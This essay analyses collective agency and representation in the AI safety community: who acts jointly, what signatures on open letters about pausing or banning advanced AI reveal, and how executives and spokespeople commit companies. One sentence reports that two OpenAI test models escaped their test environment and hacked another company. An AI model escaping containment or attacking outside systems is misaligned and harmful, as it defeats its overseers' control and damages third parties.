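A group can act jointly whatever percentage of its members support the act. All ten members could have privately disliked the idea of the conference and still held it because none of them wanted to let the others down. And if only Carla had the authority to book the hall, she could have stopped the conference even if the other nine were eager. Evidence of what members thought is therefore needed separately from evidence of who acted.

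### Four acts in one field

The same distinctions apply to a whole field. Suppose again that 1,000 people belong to the AI safety community and that four things happen in one year.

In the first case, forty researchers take jobs at the same AI company. Each saw an advertisement, compared salaries and decided alone. "They took jobs at the company" is true on the distributive reading because each of them took one, just as each of the people who ran from the rain ran to the shelter. "They doubled the size of its safety team" is not true on that reading, because no single researcher doubled it. Ludwig's analysis would count the doubling as something they did together without intending to, like blocking a doorway. Salomone-Sehr would probably disagree, since he denies that heavy coffee drinkers act together when their combined demand strains the water supply where coffee grows. On either view,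 the forty had no joint purpose, and the other 960 had no part in the doubling. The answer would change if a careers adviser had recruited the forty for a plan to influence the company from inside, and they had gone because of that plan.

Second, twelve organisations campaign for a law on testing AI models. They agree on a list of demands and speak every week. Three of them brief politicians, five find experts to testify and four buy advertisements. This is collective action by twelve organisations. They may have 150 staff between them, some of whom, like Carla, think the campaign is a mistake. Writing that "the AI safety community campaigned for the law" would credit at least 850 people with work they didn't do, including any who testified against it. If the twelve had pushed for the same law without any contact, there would have been twelve separate campaigns. If it turned out that two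 of them only joined the weekly calls, it would be more accurate to say that the other ten campaigned.

The third act is a grant. A foundation gives two million dollars to an institute, whose researchers use it to develop a method for catching AI models that lie. The foundation made the grant through the staff and directors whose job is to decide on grants. In Ludwig's example, someone who hires an assassin causes a death, but the assassin does the killing, because "kill" applies only when the death doesn't come about mainly through someone else's action. "Develop" seems to work the same way, so the foundation paid for the method but didn't develop it. The community as a whole neither made the grant nor developed the method. This would be true even if the foundation supplied most of the field's money, though that would be a reason to watch its grants closely.

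Finally, a member of the community named Maya founds an AI firm with her own savings. "The community founded a firm" is false on both readings. On the distributive reading there would have to be a thousand firms, and on the collective reading one firm with a thousand founders. Perhaps Maya got the idea from posts on the community's forum and met her first engineers at one of its conferences. Those facts may be essential to explaining why the firm exists, and a historian would be right to include them. They don't make the people who wrote the posts founders, any more than Ellen held the conference. (OpenAI and Anthropic each had several founders and outside backers, so the real cases are less simple than Maya's.)

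### Causing, contributing, authorising and failing to prevent

Knowing who acted doesn't settle who is to blame. The prisoners built the bridge, but few people would blame them for it. A lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown is to blame for doing nothing.

Suppose Maya's firm releases a model, and a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. The criminal is the obvious person to blame, but several other people are connected to the harm in different ways.

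Maya's release of the model was one of the *causes* of the shutdown if the criminal could not have carried it out without the model. To establish this, we have to know what he would have done if she had not released it. If three other firms offered equally capable models, he might have used one of those.

The engineers who trained the model *contributed*. A person can contribute without making any difference to the outcome. If forty engineers worked on the model and thirty would have been enough, the firm would still have released it if any one of them had not taken part, but not if none of them had. An academic whose published method improved the model also contributed, though he may never have heard of the firm. Whether a contributor deserves blame depends on what she could have foreseen and what choice she had, so the academic may be much less to blame than the engineers.

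The firm's directors *authorised* the release by voting for it. Only someone with authority over a decision can authorise it. A famous researcher told an audience that Maya was the right person to build such a model. He encouraged her, and perhaps ought to regret it, but she didn't need his permission. Nobody has authority over all the members of the AI safety community, so nobody could have authorised the firm on the community's behalf.

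The firm's head of safety saw test results showing what the model could do to a hospital and kept quiet. He *failed to prevent* the harm. That charge is fair only if he could have done something with a reasonable chance of working and had a duty to do it. Both are plausible in his case. They are much less plausible for a graduate student in another country who had no access to the results and whose objections Maya would never have read. Anyone who says "the community should have stopped her" therefore needs to explain who in the community could have done so, and how.

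### Responsibility for failing to organise

Sometimes several people together could have prevented a harm that none of them could have prevented alone. In *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970), Virginia Held argued that even strangers with no organisation can be responsible in such a case. She imagined passengers in a subway car who watch one man beat and strangle another. Together they could easily restrain the attacker, but nobody moves and the victim dies. Held thought that when any reasonable person can see what needs doing, a random collection of people can be responsible for not doing it.

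In her second, less obvious case, a building has collapsed on a man, and three strangers could free him if they worked together. They disagree about which of several methods is best, and he dies while they argue. Held thought the three could be responsible for failing to turn themselves into a group that could choose a method, for example by following whoever seemed to know most about buildings. She didn't think they were responsible for failing to carry out one particular rescue, since it wasn't clear which one to choose.

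People who blame the AI safety community for never having organised itself can use Held's argument only where any reasonable member could see that some joint action was better than none. Her case works because the three strangers all want the man out and any of the methods would be better than none. Members of the community disagree about whether the most commonly proposed joint actions, such as a campaign for a pause, would help at all.

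One objection to Held is that a random collection of people cannot consider what it ought to do, so it is hard to see how it could have a duty or fail in one. Each stranger could have spoken up, but not doing so is an individual failure. Blaming the collection can also be unjust. If one of the three had begged the other two to stop arguing and follow her lead, and they had ignored her, the three would still have failed to organise even though she had done everything she could.

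Stephanie Collins avoids this problem in *Group Duties* (2019) by dividing groups into three kinds. A *collective* has a procedure for making decisions as a group, as a company or a state does. The members of a *coalition* share a goal and respond to each other in pursuing it, but have no such procedure. A *combination* is any other collection of people, such as the passengers in the subway car. Collins argues that only collectives can have duties as groups, while members of coalitions and combinations have individual duties to coordinate with the others, which may include a duty to help form a collective.

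Maya's firm and the foundation are collectives. The twelve campaigning organisations form a coalition, and would become a collective if they set up a committee whose votes bound them all. The forty researchers who took jobs separately are a combination.

The community as a whole is harder to classify, because the answer depends on how one describes its goal. If the goal is that AI should go well, nearly everyone shares it, including people who want to build AI as fast as possible. Ludwig notes that people who act together need only share a plan at a suitable level of abstraction, such as reforming campaign finance. But "make AI go well" is too abstract to give members much guidance on how to respond to one another. On most concrete policy questions, members pursue opposing goals, so the community is better described as a combination with coalitions and collectives inside it.

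Collins's view also has an awkward consequence. A coalition can do as much damage as a collective, yet it has no duties as a group as long as it avoids adopting a procedure. Collins can answer that each member is still responsible for their own actions. That usually seems enough, but it may leave a gap. Suppose the forty researchers could stop a dangerous release by refusing to work on it, but each has good reason to expect the others to carry on. Each asks two or three colleagues, gets evasive answers and gives up. Perhaps each has done what one could fairly ask of a single employee, so nobody has failed in a duty, even though together they could have prevented the harm.

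Held would say that the forty were responsible for not organising. Many people will find that closer to the truth, at least if a meeting in the canteen would have been enough to organise them. But each person's blame still depends on what they did. A researcher who spent the week going from desk to desk asking the others to refuse is one of the forty who failed to organise, but she is not to blame for that failure.

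## What a signature on an open letter shows

People often cite the signatures on an open letter to show where the AI safety community stands. The best-known example is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called for a six-month pause only on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. A signature doesn't show which lines of a letter the signatory disagrees with, because nobody can cross out lines before signing. It still looks like better evidence than a survey answer because people sign publicly, under their own names.

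### What signatories may mean

Suppose four people signed a letter that describes nine dangers of AI and asks the government for a six-month pause. Nora agrees with all of it. Omar thinks several of the dangers are exaggerated but wants the pause. Priya doubts that a pause would work, but she agrees with most of the letter and expects it to do more good than harm. Quentin opposes a pause and signed because he wants politicians to pay attention to AI.

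If readers knew these reasons, they could infer something different from each name. They could quote any line of the letter as Nora's opinion. They could expect Omar to support a bill for a pause, but they couldn't assume he fears any particular danger on the list. Priya might support or oppose the bill. Quentin's signature would show only that he thinks AI is important enough to justify signing a text he partly rejects.

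Readers usually don't know why someone signed a letter, and they assume that signers want the request granted. Quentin relies on this. Politicians notice his name because they think he supports the pause, and they would care much less if he had written "I am against this" beside it. So it is fair to say that he called for a pause, and he can hardly complain if people are surprised when he testifies against one. But it would be a mistake to count him among those who think a pause is a good idea, because he never thought so.

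### Who signed the pause letter, and why

People much like Priya and Quentin signed the real letter. For *Why They're Worried*, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Struckman and Kupiec (2023), asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred whose addresses were public and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, sending 143 emails in all. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signatories.

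Almost none of these people had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one. Several didn't think a pause was the right step. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought that "the request was not the right one" and that the reasons for it were also wrong. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter.

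They signed because of the effect they hoped the letter would have. Baeza-Yates saw that the prominent names at the top could give it a public impact. Vardi valued it as the first public statement by many technology leaders that AI is too important to leave to the free market. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, did think a pause would be wise, and also thought the letter gave companies cover for being cautious. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, sounded most like Priya. "You weigh it up," he said, and on average the letter matched what he believed.

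Most of them also did not share the fear of extinction that many people associate with the letter. James Koppel, a software researcher, did, and argued that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity is reason enough not to build such systems. Others talked about misinformation, lost jobs, the treatment of the low-paid workers who label training data, or the power of a few companies. But everyone the students heard from agreed that AI development was moving too fast, so "these signatories wanted AI development to slow down" summarizes their opinions better than "they wanted a six-month pause" or "they feared extinction".

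The study has weaknesses. Struckman and Kupiec wrote it for a university course, without peer review, and they admit to a very small sample and "unabashed sampling bias". About three-quarters of their emails led to no contribution, and people with reservations may have been more eager to explain themselves than people who simply agreed with the letter. Most of the conversations took place a month or more after the letter appeared, when critics had already attacked it, so some signatories may have remembered their hopes for a pause as more modest than they had been. The paper also tends to use "many" or "few" instead of numbers. It can't show what share of the early signatories rejected the central request, let alone what share of the tens of thousands who signed later. But it does show that some people signed a request they disagreed with. A few clear cases are enough for that, and the interviewees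 had read and approved the students' account of their views.

The Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, also acknowledged in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that not all signatories "agree with us a hundred percent". Its staff wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. The other signatories only learned of the letter when the institute asked them to sign, so they had no chance to negotiate the wording.

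A few people on the early list hadn't signed the letter; someone had maliciously added their names. The Future of Life Institute now confirms email addresses, filters out duplicates and has a staff member review the names. The total is also uncertain. Struckman and Kupiec put it at more than 50,000 within two months, while the letter's own page shows 31,810, perhaps because the higher figure includes unchecked signatures.

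### Three texts with different requests

Two later texts are much shorter. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms all humans at nearly every mental task. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the full text.

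| Text | What signatories ask for | Could a signatory train a larger model the next day without contradicting it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | At least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Not if it would be more powerful than GPT-4 |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | That the world treat the risk as a priority | Yes |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | No superintelligence until both conditions hold | Yes, unless it might turn out to be superintelligence |

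Some people who signed the extinction statement would have been very unlikely to sign a call for a pause. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the company heads Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, as well as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited computer scientists. According to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told the New York Times that the center kept the text short to unite experts who might disagree on specifics.

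Because the sentence is so broad, a signature on it is a poor guide to what the signatory wants done. One signatory may want a pause, another a licensing system, and a third may want her own company to build superintelligence first because she trusts it more than its rivals. They may also disagree about the size of the danger, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can still think it deserves as much effort as pandemics. A signature also doesn't prove sincerity. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the possibility that the warning was a marketing ploy by people with powerful technology to sell.

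The sentence does have some content, because nobody who considers extinction by AI a fantasy could sincerely sign it. Emily Bender, a professor of computational linguistics, called it a "wall of shame" for the people who signed it, according to AIwire (2023).

### Signing in 2023 but not in 2025

Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, writes in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* that he personally invited the chief executives of all the leading US AI companies to sign the 2025 statement, and that none did. Altman and Amodei had both signed the 2023 extinction statement. They need not have changed their minds about the danger in between. Someone who believes that superintelligence could kill everyone, and that his own company is most likely to build it safely, can accept the 2023 statement and reject a ban.

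Tegmark thinks the 2025 statement conveniently separates his two camps, those who would race to superintelligence and those who would not, but it sorts some people wrongly. One commenter on his post had signed in 2023 and would happily have signed again if the only condition had been scientific consensus on safety. The commenter objected to the requirement of public support, citing Brexit and a scepticism of direct democracy that came from decades in California. Anyone sorting people by the list of names would put this commenter with those who favour racing, although they seem to want nobody to build superintelligence before it is safe.

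The conditions also caused trouble with critics. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, thought the statement counterproductive. In an exchange quoted in *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, he said he would have kept silent about a text that simply said nobody should ever build superintelligence. The condition that it be safe first worried him because he didn't see how existing research could continue under such a rule. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, was surprised because he had assumed the condition was a concession to people like Ball.

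Even those who signed don't agree on what they asked for. One of them, writing in Asia Times, calls the statement an "unequivocal call for a global ban" and contrasts it with the temporary pause of 2023. Another, who had held off on earlier "pause AI" appeals, describes it in *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence* as a call for a pause on superintelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who reported Ball's exchange, also signed, but he doesn't think it is a call to pause at this time. He thinks it only rules out actions with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence under anything like present conditions. On that reading, someone who thinks superintelligence is many years away should expect the statement to change little for now. A commenter on Tegmark's post argued that it needn't involve laws, since strong professional norms have worked elsewhere, such as the press's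 practice of not naming victims of sexual assault.

Tegmark defends the loose wording by pointing out that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". This is a good defence of a campaign statement, because campaigners have to win support for a principle before anyone will draft a law. But a legislator still can't tell from the signatures how many signatories would back her bill. She might lose those who wanted a permanent ban, those who wanted only a professional norm, and those who would accept a ban but not her way of enforcing it.

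### The so-called pause letters

Of the two texts of 2023, only the March letter called for a pause, and the comparison of AI to pandemics and nuclear war comes from the extinction statement. Some later writers treat the two as if they made the same request. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Sydney, describes "public letters" of that year that called for a pause, some of them comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and says they are known as "The Pause letters".

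Johnson then reports an objection by other researchers, who noted that some of the main signatories were chief executives who could carry out a pause themselves. If Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had signed a call for a pause and kept training larger models, they would look like hypocrites. However, the text they signed in May does not commit anyone to stopping. A critic can still ask the hard question of why people who consider reducing the risk of extinction a global priority keep building the technology they fear. They could answer that others would build it less carefully, but that would be a weak excuse if they had publicly demanded a pause and then ignored it.

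The merged label also makes a poll hard to interpret. According to Johnson, 59% of 2,407 American respondents supported "the Pause letters". A person can agree that reducing the risk of extinction should be a priority and still oppose a six-month halt, so a reader needs to know which of the two the 59% supported.

Headlines can have a similar effect. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* is accurate about the Future of Life Institute, which published both the pause letter and the 2025 statement, but readers could easily apply the label to everyone who signed the 2025 statement. Mowshowitz signed both the extinction statement and the 2025 statement but declined to sign the pause letter. He complains that for years people have used that letter to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI, as if they had all wanted a pause in 2023 or wanted one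 now. It isn't difficult to keep the texts apart, as the Los Angeles Times did on the day the extinction statement came out.

### Missing names

When a well-known researcher's name is missing from an open letter, the reason is often something other than disagreement. In 2025 a LessWrong user called Ishual and others circulated a statement supporting a ban on superintelligence, mainly among technical safety researchers outside the leading companies. Some declined to sign although they agreed with the view it expressed, and *Making legible that many experts think we are not on track* lists their reasons.

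Many of the reasons concerned the text. People found a term ambiguous, preferred to put the point in their own words, or wanted the text to mention a concern of their own. Some objected that it didn't explain how anyone would lift the ban. Others felt able to judge the technical facts but not to recommend a policy, or didn't think of themselves as experts. Still others disliked publicity or thought the safety community should save its limited political capital, perhaps until after a catastrophe.

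The post doesn't say how many people gave each reason. Its writers wanted signatures and tried to answer most of the objections, so they may have stated them less strongly than the objectors would have. They also had an interest in believing that people who turned them down secretly agreed. Still, the reasons are ordinary, and the writers concede that people have a good reason not to sign if the statement doesn't accurately capture their views.

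Other people never get the chance to sign. One commenter on the post had secretly circulated the 2025 superintelligence statement before its publication, and thought its organisers had secured some of the major names before it reached him. Anyone outside such a private network may first hear of a letter when it appears in the news. Another commenter suggested that organisers start by asking researchers what they would sign, and guessed that the Center for AI Safety had done something similar in 2023. This makes the wording more likely to be acceptable to the people consulted, but others may still object to it.

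Fear for their jobs also keeps some people from signing. One company employee told Tegmark he would otherwise have signed. Tegmark invited such people to email him to say that they would sign if a certain number of colleagues did. Suppose six people at a company would each sign if five others did. If each waits for the others, none of them signs, and the company seems to have no supporters of a ban. If all six email Tegmark, he can tell them that there are enough of them, and they can all sign at once.

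The OpenAI employee who had called the statement vague assured colleagues that signing wouldn't harm them, and knew of nobody who had faced pushback for signing an earlier petition for a California AI bill. Someone replied that people probably also fear how the company might treat them in the future.

Ishual and the others argue that every silence helps to convince society that experts aren't worried, and add that absence of evidence is evidence of absence. They may well be right about how the public reacts, but how much a missing name shows depends on how many supporters would have signed. Suppose 600 people in a field of 1,000 support a ban. If 60 of them sign and no opponents do, 540 of the 940 non-signatories are supporters, so learning that someone didn't sign lowers the chance that she supports the ban only from 60% to 57%. If 480 of the supporters had signed, only 120 of the 520 non-signatories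 would be supporters, and the chance would fall to 23%. In general, if a share *p* of the field supports the request, a share *r* of those supporters sign, and no opponents do, the chance that a non-signatory is a supporter is *p*(1 − *r*)/(1 − *pr*).

A missing name is strong evidence of disagreement only when nearly every supporter would have signed. That is more plausible for people who were invited to sign, like the chief executives Tegmark approached, than for a researcher who may never have seen the letter. Even then, readers can't tell from a refusal whether the person objects to the whole idea or to one clause. A public statement like Bender's makes the objection much clearer.

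### What a list proves about a field

A list of signatures can refute the claim that nobody holds a certain view. Hinton's and Bengio's names under the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, for example, show that some serious computer scientists worry about extinction from AI. The statement had the more ambitious purpose of creating common knowledge of the "growing number" of experts who take the most severe risks seriously. The list made many worried experts visible to each other and to the public, but it couldn't show by itself that their number was growing. Some of the industry leaders who signed had already been worried in private, so their signatures may show a new willingness to say so publicly.

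Long lists don't show what share of a field agrees either. By 2026 the Future of Life Institute counted 134,015 signatures on the superintelligence statement. The signatories include Prince Harry, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* calls them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. That breadth may impress politicians, but most signatories come from outside the field. Roytburg and Miller's widest count of the field was 20,690 authors, so even if all of them had signed, more than 113,000 signatures would have come from other people.

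Identifying which signers belong to the field would help, but it wouldn't show how much of the field supports the letter. Suppose 200 of the field's 1,000 members sign, and all 200 support its request. Support in the field could then be anywhere from 20% to 100%, because nobody knows what the other 800 think. If 150 of those 800 sign a letter opposing the request, support can be at most 85%.

Organisers could make their lists more informative by publishing how many people they invited. If they invited 250 members and 200 signed, a reader would know that at least 80% of those invited were willing to support the letter in public. The reader would still need to know how the organisers chose the 250, since people collecting signatures have good reason to start with those they expect to say yes.

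## When staff, leaders or spokespeople speak for an organisation or a field

In July 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed an open letter along with more than a thousand other employees of AI companies. His signature alone shows only what he thought, though many people would say that Anthropic signed the letter. Anthropic also published a statement supporting the letter, and that statement is the evidence of the company's position. An organisation takes a position when somebody with the authority to do so states it in an official role. A chief executive usually has that authority, but he can also sign a letter in a personal capacity.

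### Acting through someone else

Ludwig's *Proxy Agency* (2017) examines how one person's act can count as the act of another person or a group. When a company's lawyers file the right papers, the company has filed for bankruptcy. If you give someone power of attorney to sell your house, you are the seller even though they sign the documents. Reporters describe such cases easily. In an example from Ludwig's *Proxy Assertion*, Kevin Lewis delivered Barack Obama's denial of Donald Trump's phone-tapping accusation, and a reporter wrote that Obama had answered "through his spokesperson Kevin Lewis".

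In the simplest case, a group agrees on a message and appoints a spokeswoman to deliver it. Ludwig thinks the group must have authorised both her and the message, and the audience must be able to recognise that she is speaking in her role. Her words then count as the group's announcement and commit it to act accordingly. If she adds that she can't stand the new office, that remark isn't part of the group's announcement.

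The requirement about the audience may be too strong. If a company's press officer announces a product recall to reporters who take her for an intern and ignore her, the company still seems to have announced the recall, even if it has to hold a second press conference. But the requirement explains why people argue about remarks executives make at parties or on podcasts, where nobody can tell which role they are speaking in.

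Most proxies have more freedom than a messenger. In another of Ludwig's examples, a club lets its president hire the office staff, and she hires John Smith. The club has then hired him, even though members who have never heard of him did not intend to hire him in particular. Proxies can also appoint other proxies, as when a manager hires people who will represent the firm.

Ludwig argues that people who join an organisation later, and who had no say in its structure, accept that structure by joining, much as someone can accept a contract without reading the fine print. This is a strained description of a safety researcher who takes a job at an AI company hoping to overturn its policies, but she knows when she joins that the company has people who speak for it. The AI safety field has no such arrangement for people to accept when they start working in it.

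### The limits of a spokesperson's authority

Marsili (2023), in *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, distinguishes proxy assertions from assertions that people make together, as two scientists do when they write a paper. He also notes that a spokesperson's authority can be limited in many ways. A Volkswagen lawyer might be allowed to speak about legal matters but not finance, only at weekends when the usual team is away, or only as long as he doesn't contradict the company's earlier statements. Instead of listing every limit, Marsili requires that the spokesperson have the authority to say that particular thing on the group's behalf, in that context, and use it. The authority doesn't have to be legitimate, and people can acquire it by agreement, inheritance or even force.

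Marsili adds that a group asserts only what it explicitly presents as true. He invents a company, Nicotella, that knows the batteries in its e-cigarettes can explode. Its advertisements truthfully state only that the smoke is safe. Nicotella has misled its customers, but it hasn't asserted that the product is safe.

Garibay Garcia (2025), in *Authority and group assertion*, argues that people speak for a group, whether alone or together, only if they exercise the authority to assert something on its behalf. If that is right, five hundred engineers who sign a letter can speak for themselves, but their number alone doesn't let them state their company's position.

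### From a signature to a binding commitment

The table compares four things that might happen at an invented AI company.

| Event | Whose position it shows | What outsiders can demand of the company |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer signs a letter in favour of slowing down, and the letter lists her employer | The engineer's | Nothing |
| The chief executive writes on his own account that the industry should slow down | The chief executive's | An explanation, if the company does the opposite |
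| The company publishes a statement that the industry should slow down | The company's | That it not lobby for the opposite |
| The company signs a contract with a regulator to stop training under stated conditions | The company's | That it stop when those conditions arise |

The chief executive's post is the hardest to classify, because he could commit the company and some executives announce company news on their personal accounts. The wording can help readers decide. If he writes "we are delaying our next model", customers can reasonably take it as the company's announcement. If he writes "I sometimes wonder whether we should all slow down", they learn only what he is thinking, though investors have good reason to pay attention.

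On the day the July letter appeared, Sam Altman told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt, according to CNN. "We" could mean OpenAI, the industry or humanity, and "may" leaves open whether it will happen. The remark is good evidence of what Altman was considering, but it did not commit OpenAI to slowing down.

A company statement is firmer but still easy to withdraw. A commitment is binding only if somebody outside the company can enforce it and its conditions are clear enough to show whether the company has kept it.

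### What the July letter asked for

The letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July 2026, the week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped their test environment and hacked another company. Its signatories argue that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it. No company or country wants to slow down alone, and the means to slow everyone down together don't exist. The signatories therefore asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools, some technical and some for governance, that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

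The employees who signed the letter asked for the ability to slow AI development, without asking anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thinks this distinction made the letter acceptable to people who doubt that it is time to slow down, or who hold different views of the danger.

The signatories' comments support him. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that to survive, "we must coordinate to slow down the race". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Dean Ball signed this letter while working at OpenAI, though he had opposed the 2025 superintelligence statement, partly because he feared it would stop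 existing research. He didn't know whether or when slowing AI development might be necessary, but thought having no plan for it would be negligent.

### Headlines about a slowdown

Gold reported for CNN in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that top staff had urged the US government to slow the pace of AI development. In the next paragraph, Gold correctly says that they asked for tools, but many people read only the headline. ABC7 (2026), a Los Angeles television station, republished the story with a caption that began "AI workers call for slowdown".

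Other newsrooms were both brief and accurate. The Indian Express headline *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* matches the request almost exactly. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, used a livelier headline about "a way to slow AI down", which is fair because the signatories wanted exactly that, and explained that the letter was not a call to stop. The headline of Washenko (2026), *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*, is inexact in a different way. Pacing tools might well include regulation, but the signatories didn't ask for any particular rules in the letter, and one of them, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped that companies would start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved.

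CNN's headline is partly defensible, because Gao plainly wanted a slowdown and people who ask for brakes presumably expect to use them. But it also attributes Gao's opinion to Sawyer.

### How many employees signed

The count rose quickly. Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reported more than 1,100 on 28 July, and Stan reported 1,134 late that evening. The letter's page showed 1,171 on 29 July, and Mowshowitz gave 1,224 the day after publication.

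The signatories worked for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Thinking Machines, among others. Mowshowitz noted that Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously missing. Many signatories were very senior, including Amodei and four of Anthropic's other co-founders; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon; and Thinking Machines' chief scientist, Schulman.

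Mowshowitz also reproduces a calculation by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures on the evening of 28 July with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

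These shares are rough. Trask searched the letter's page for company names, which could count someone twice if she also left a comment. If the letter had 1,134 signatures at the time, his totals leave only 39 for all other employers, yet Mowshowitz mentions a substantial number from Meta alone. The share in the Google row may also be too high. It is based on 10,219 employees, which can only cover something like DeepMind because Google as a whole employs far more. But the letter lists many signatories simply under "Google", and some of them may work in other parts of the company.

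LinkedIn figures also depend on what people put in their profiles. But the Anthropic result doesn't change much if the headcount is wrong. The share would be 12.1% with 4,500 employees and 8.4% with 6,500, so it is reasonable to say that about a tenth of Anthropic's staff signed within a day.

It would be wrong to infer that nine-tenths of them disagreed, or that Anthropic's employees were three times as likely as OpenAI's to support the request. The organisers, supported by the non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, may have had better contacts at Anthropic. Mowshowitz thinks they concentrated on senior people at every company. He is probably right that far more than 4% of the most prominent employees signed, which matters for predicting what the companies will do, because these people influence it. Even so, their signatures are not a decision by any company.

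### What the companies stated

Anthropic and OpenAI each posted a statement. Anthropic wrote that it supported the petition and mentioned that its chief executive, several co-founders and senior staff had signed. This establishes the company's position, regardless of the views of the nine-tenths of its staff who hadn't signed by then.

OpenAI's statement was more guarded. The company believed that AI development might one day accelerate so much that "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement", and it hoped to contribute to US government-led work on the necessary tools. Stan and Mowshowitz both report that OpenAI endorsed the letter, which is a natural reading of a statement made in response to it. But OpenAI doesn't mention the letter in the words Mowshowitz quotes. By Marsili's standard, OpenAI asserted that it shared the letter's aim and only implied that it supported the letter.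 If the organisers later accused OpenAI of ignoring a petition it had endorsed, the company could reply that it never said it endorsed the petition.

Neither company promised to slow down, or to accept a limit if the tools existed. OpenAI could oppose every tool anyone proposed without contradicting its statement, though its critics could fairly ask which tool it did want.

Meta declined to comment, and Google had not responded when Gold's article appeared. On the evidence of those first reports, neither company had taken a public position on the letter. Meta's chief scientist and two senior Google executives signed it, which might have led readers to assume that their employers backed it. But the three had no evident authority to state their employers' positions in that way, and the letter's page notes that signatories made their comments in a personal capacity.

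### Claiming to speak for a field

The AI safety field has no press office to issue such a statement, but people speak in its name anyway. Michael Saward's *The Representative Claim* (2006) argues that political theorists have paid too much attention to elections. On his view, representation consists of claims that people make and others accept or reject. Each claim has five elements. A *maker* presents an *audience* with a *subject* who stands for an *object*, which relates to a *referent*.

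Suppose a think tank tells a Senate committee that its director, Irene, speaks for AI safety researchers, and describes them as cautious scientists who want licensing. The think tank is the maker, Irene is the subject and the senators are the audience. The object is this description of the researchers. The referent is the researchers themselves, some of whom want a ban and some of whom want no new law. The senators can accept the claim even if the description is inaccurate. Saward gives the real example of the British Conservative leader Michael Howard and his advisers, who depicted voters in 2005 as deeply worried about immigration, but the election result didn't support this.

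People can object to how they are represented. Saward calls this "reading back" and gives as an example the retort "who are you to tell me what I want?" He also warns that claims to represent people can silence them, because a politician who has already heard what researchers want may see no reason to ask them. But researchers who had never thought of themselves as a group may start to organise once they learn what Irene has been saying about them.

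In a shorter piece, Saward suggests asking what the people being spoken for think of a claim, and whether they have a chance to make counter-claims. Both are good questions for a reporter, but the second is more revealing, because people's silence means little if they had no chance to answer.

### Representatives nobody chose

Wendy Salkin (2024), in *Speaking for Others*, gives a fuller account of people like Irene, whom she calls informal political representatives. They speak or act for a group on a matter of public concern although no systematic procedure selected them. Salkin's well-known examples are Martin Luther King Jr. and Greta Thunberg, but a neighbour who speaks up at a council meeting can also be an informal political representative.

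On this account the audience creates the representative. It can do so by treating someone's statements as the group's own, believing what she says the group wants, or inviting her to stand in for the group when its interests are at stake. Booker T. Washington became a representative of Black Americans because President Theodore Roosevelt, a state governor and even Washington's critic W. E. B. Du Bois treated him as one. A journalist who rings the same researcher whenever she needs "the AI safety view" also makes that researcher a representative, probably without thinking about it. The role holds only for that audience and context, so a researcher who speaks for AI safety in one newspaper may not have that role anywhere else.

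People can become representatives despite their own protests, or without even knowing it, as Salkin discusses in *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives*. If such a person has a lot of influence, she may have to disavow the role publicly, unless that would be too great a burden. In AI safety, a short post saying "I only speak for myself" would usually be enough.

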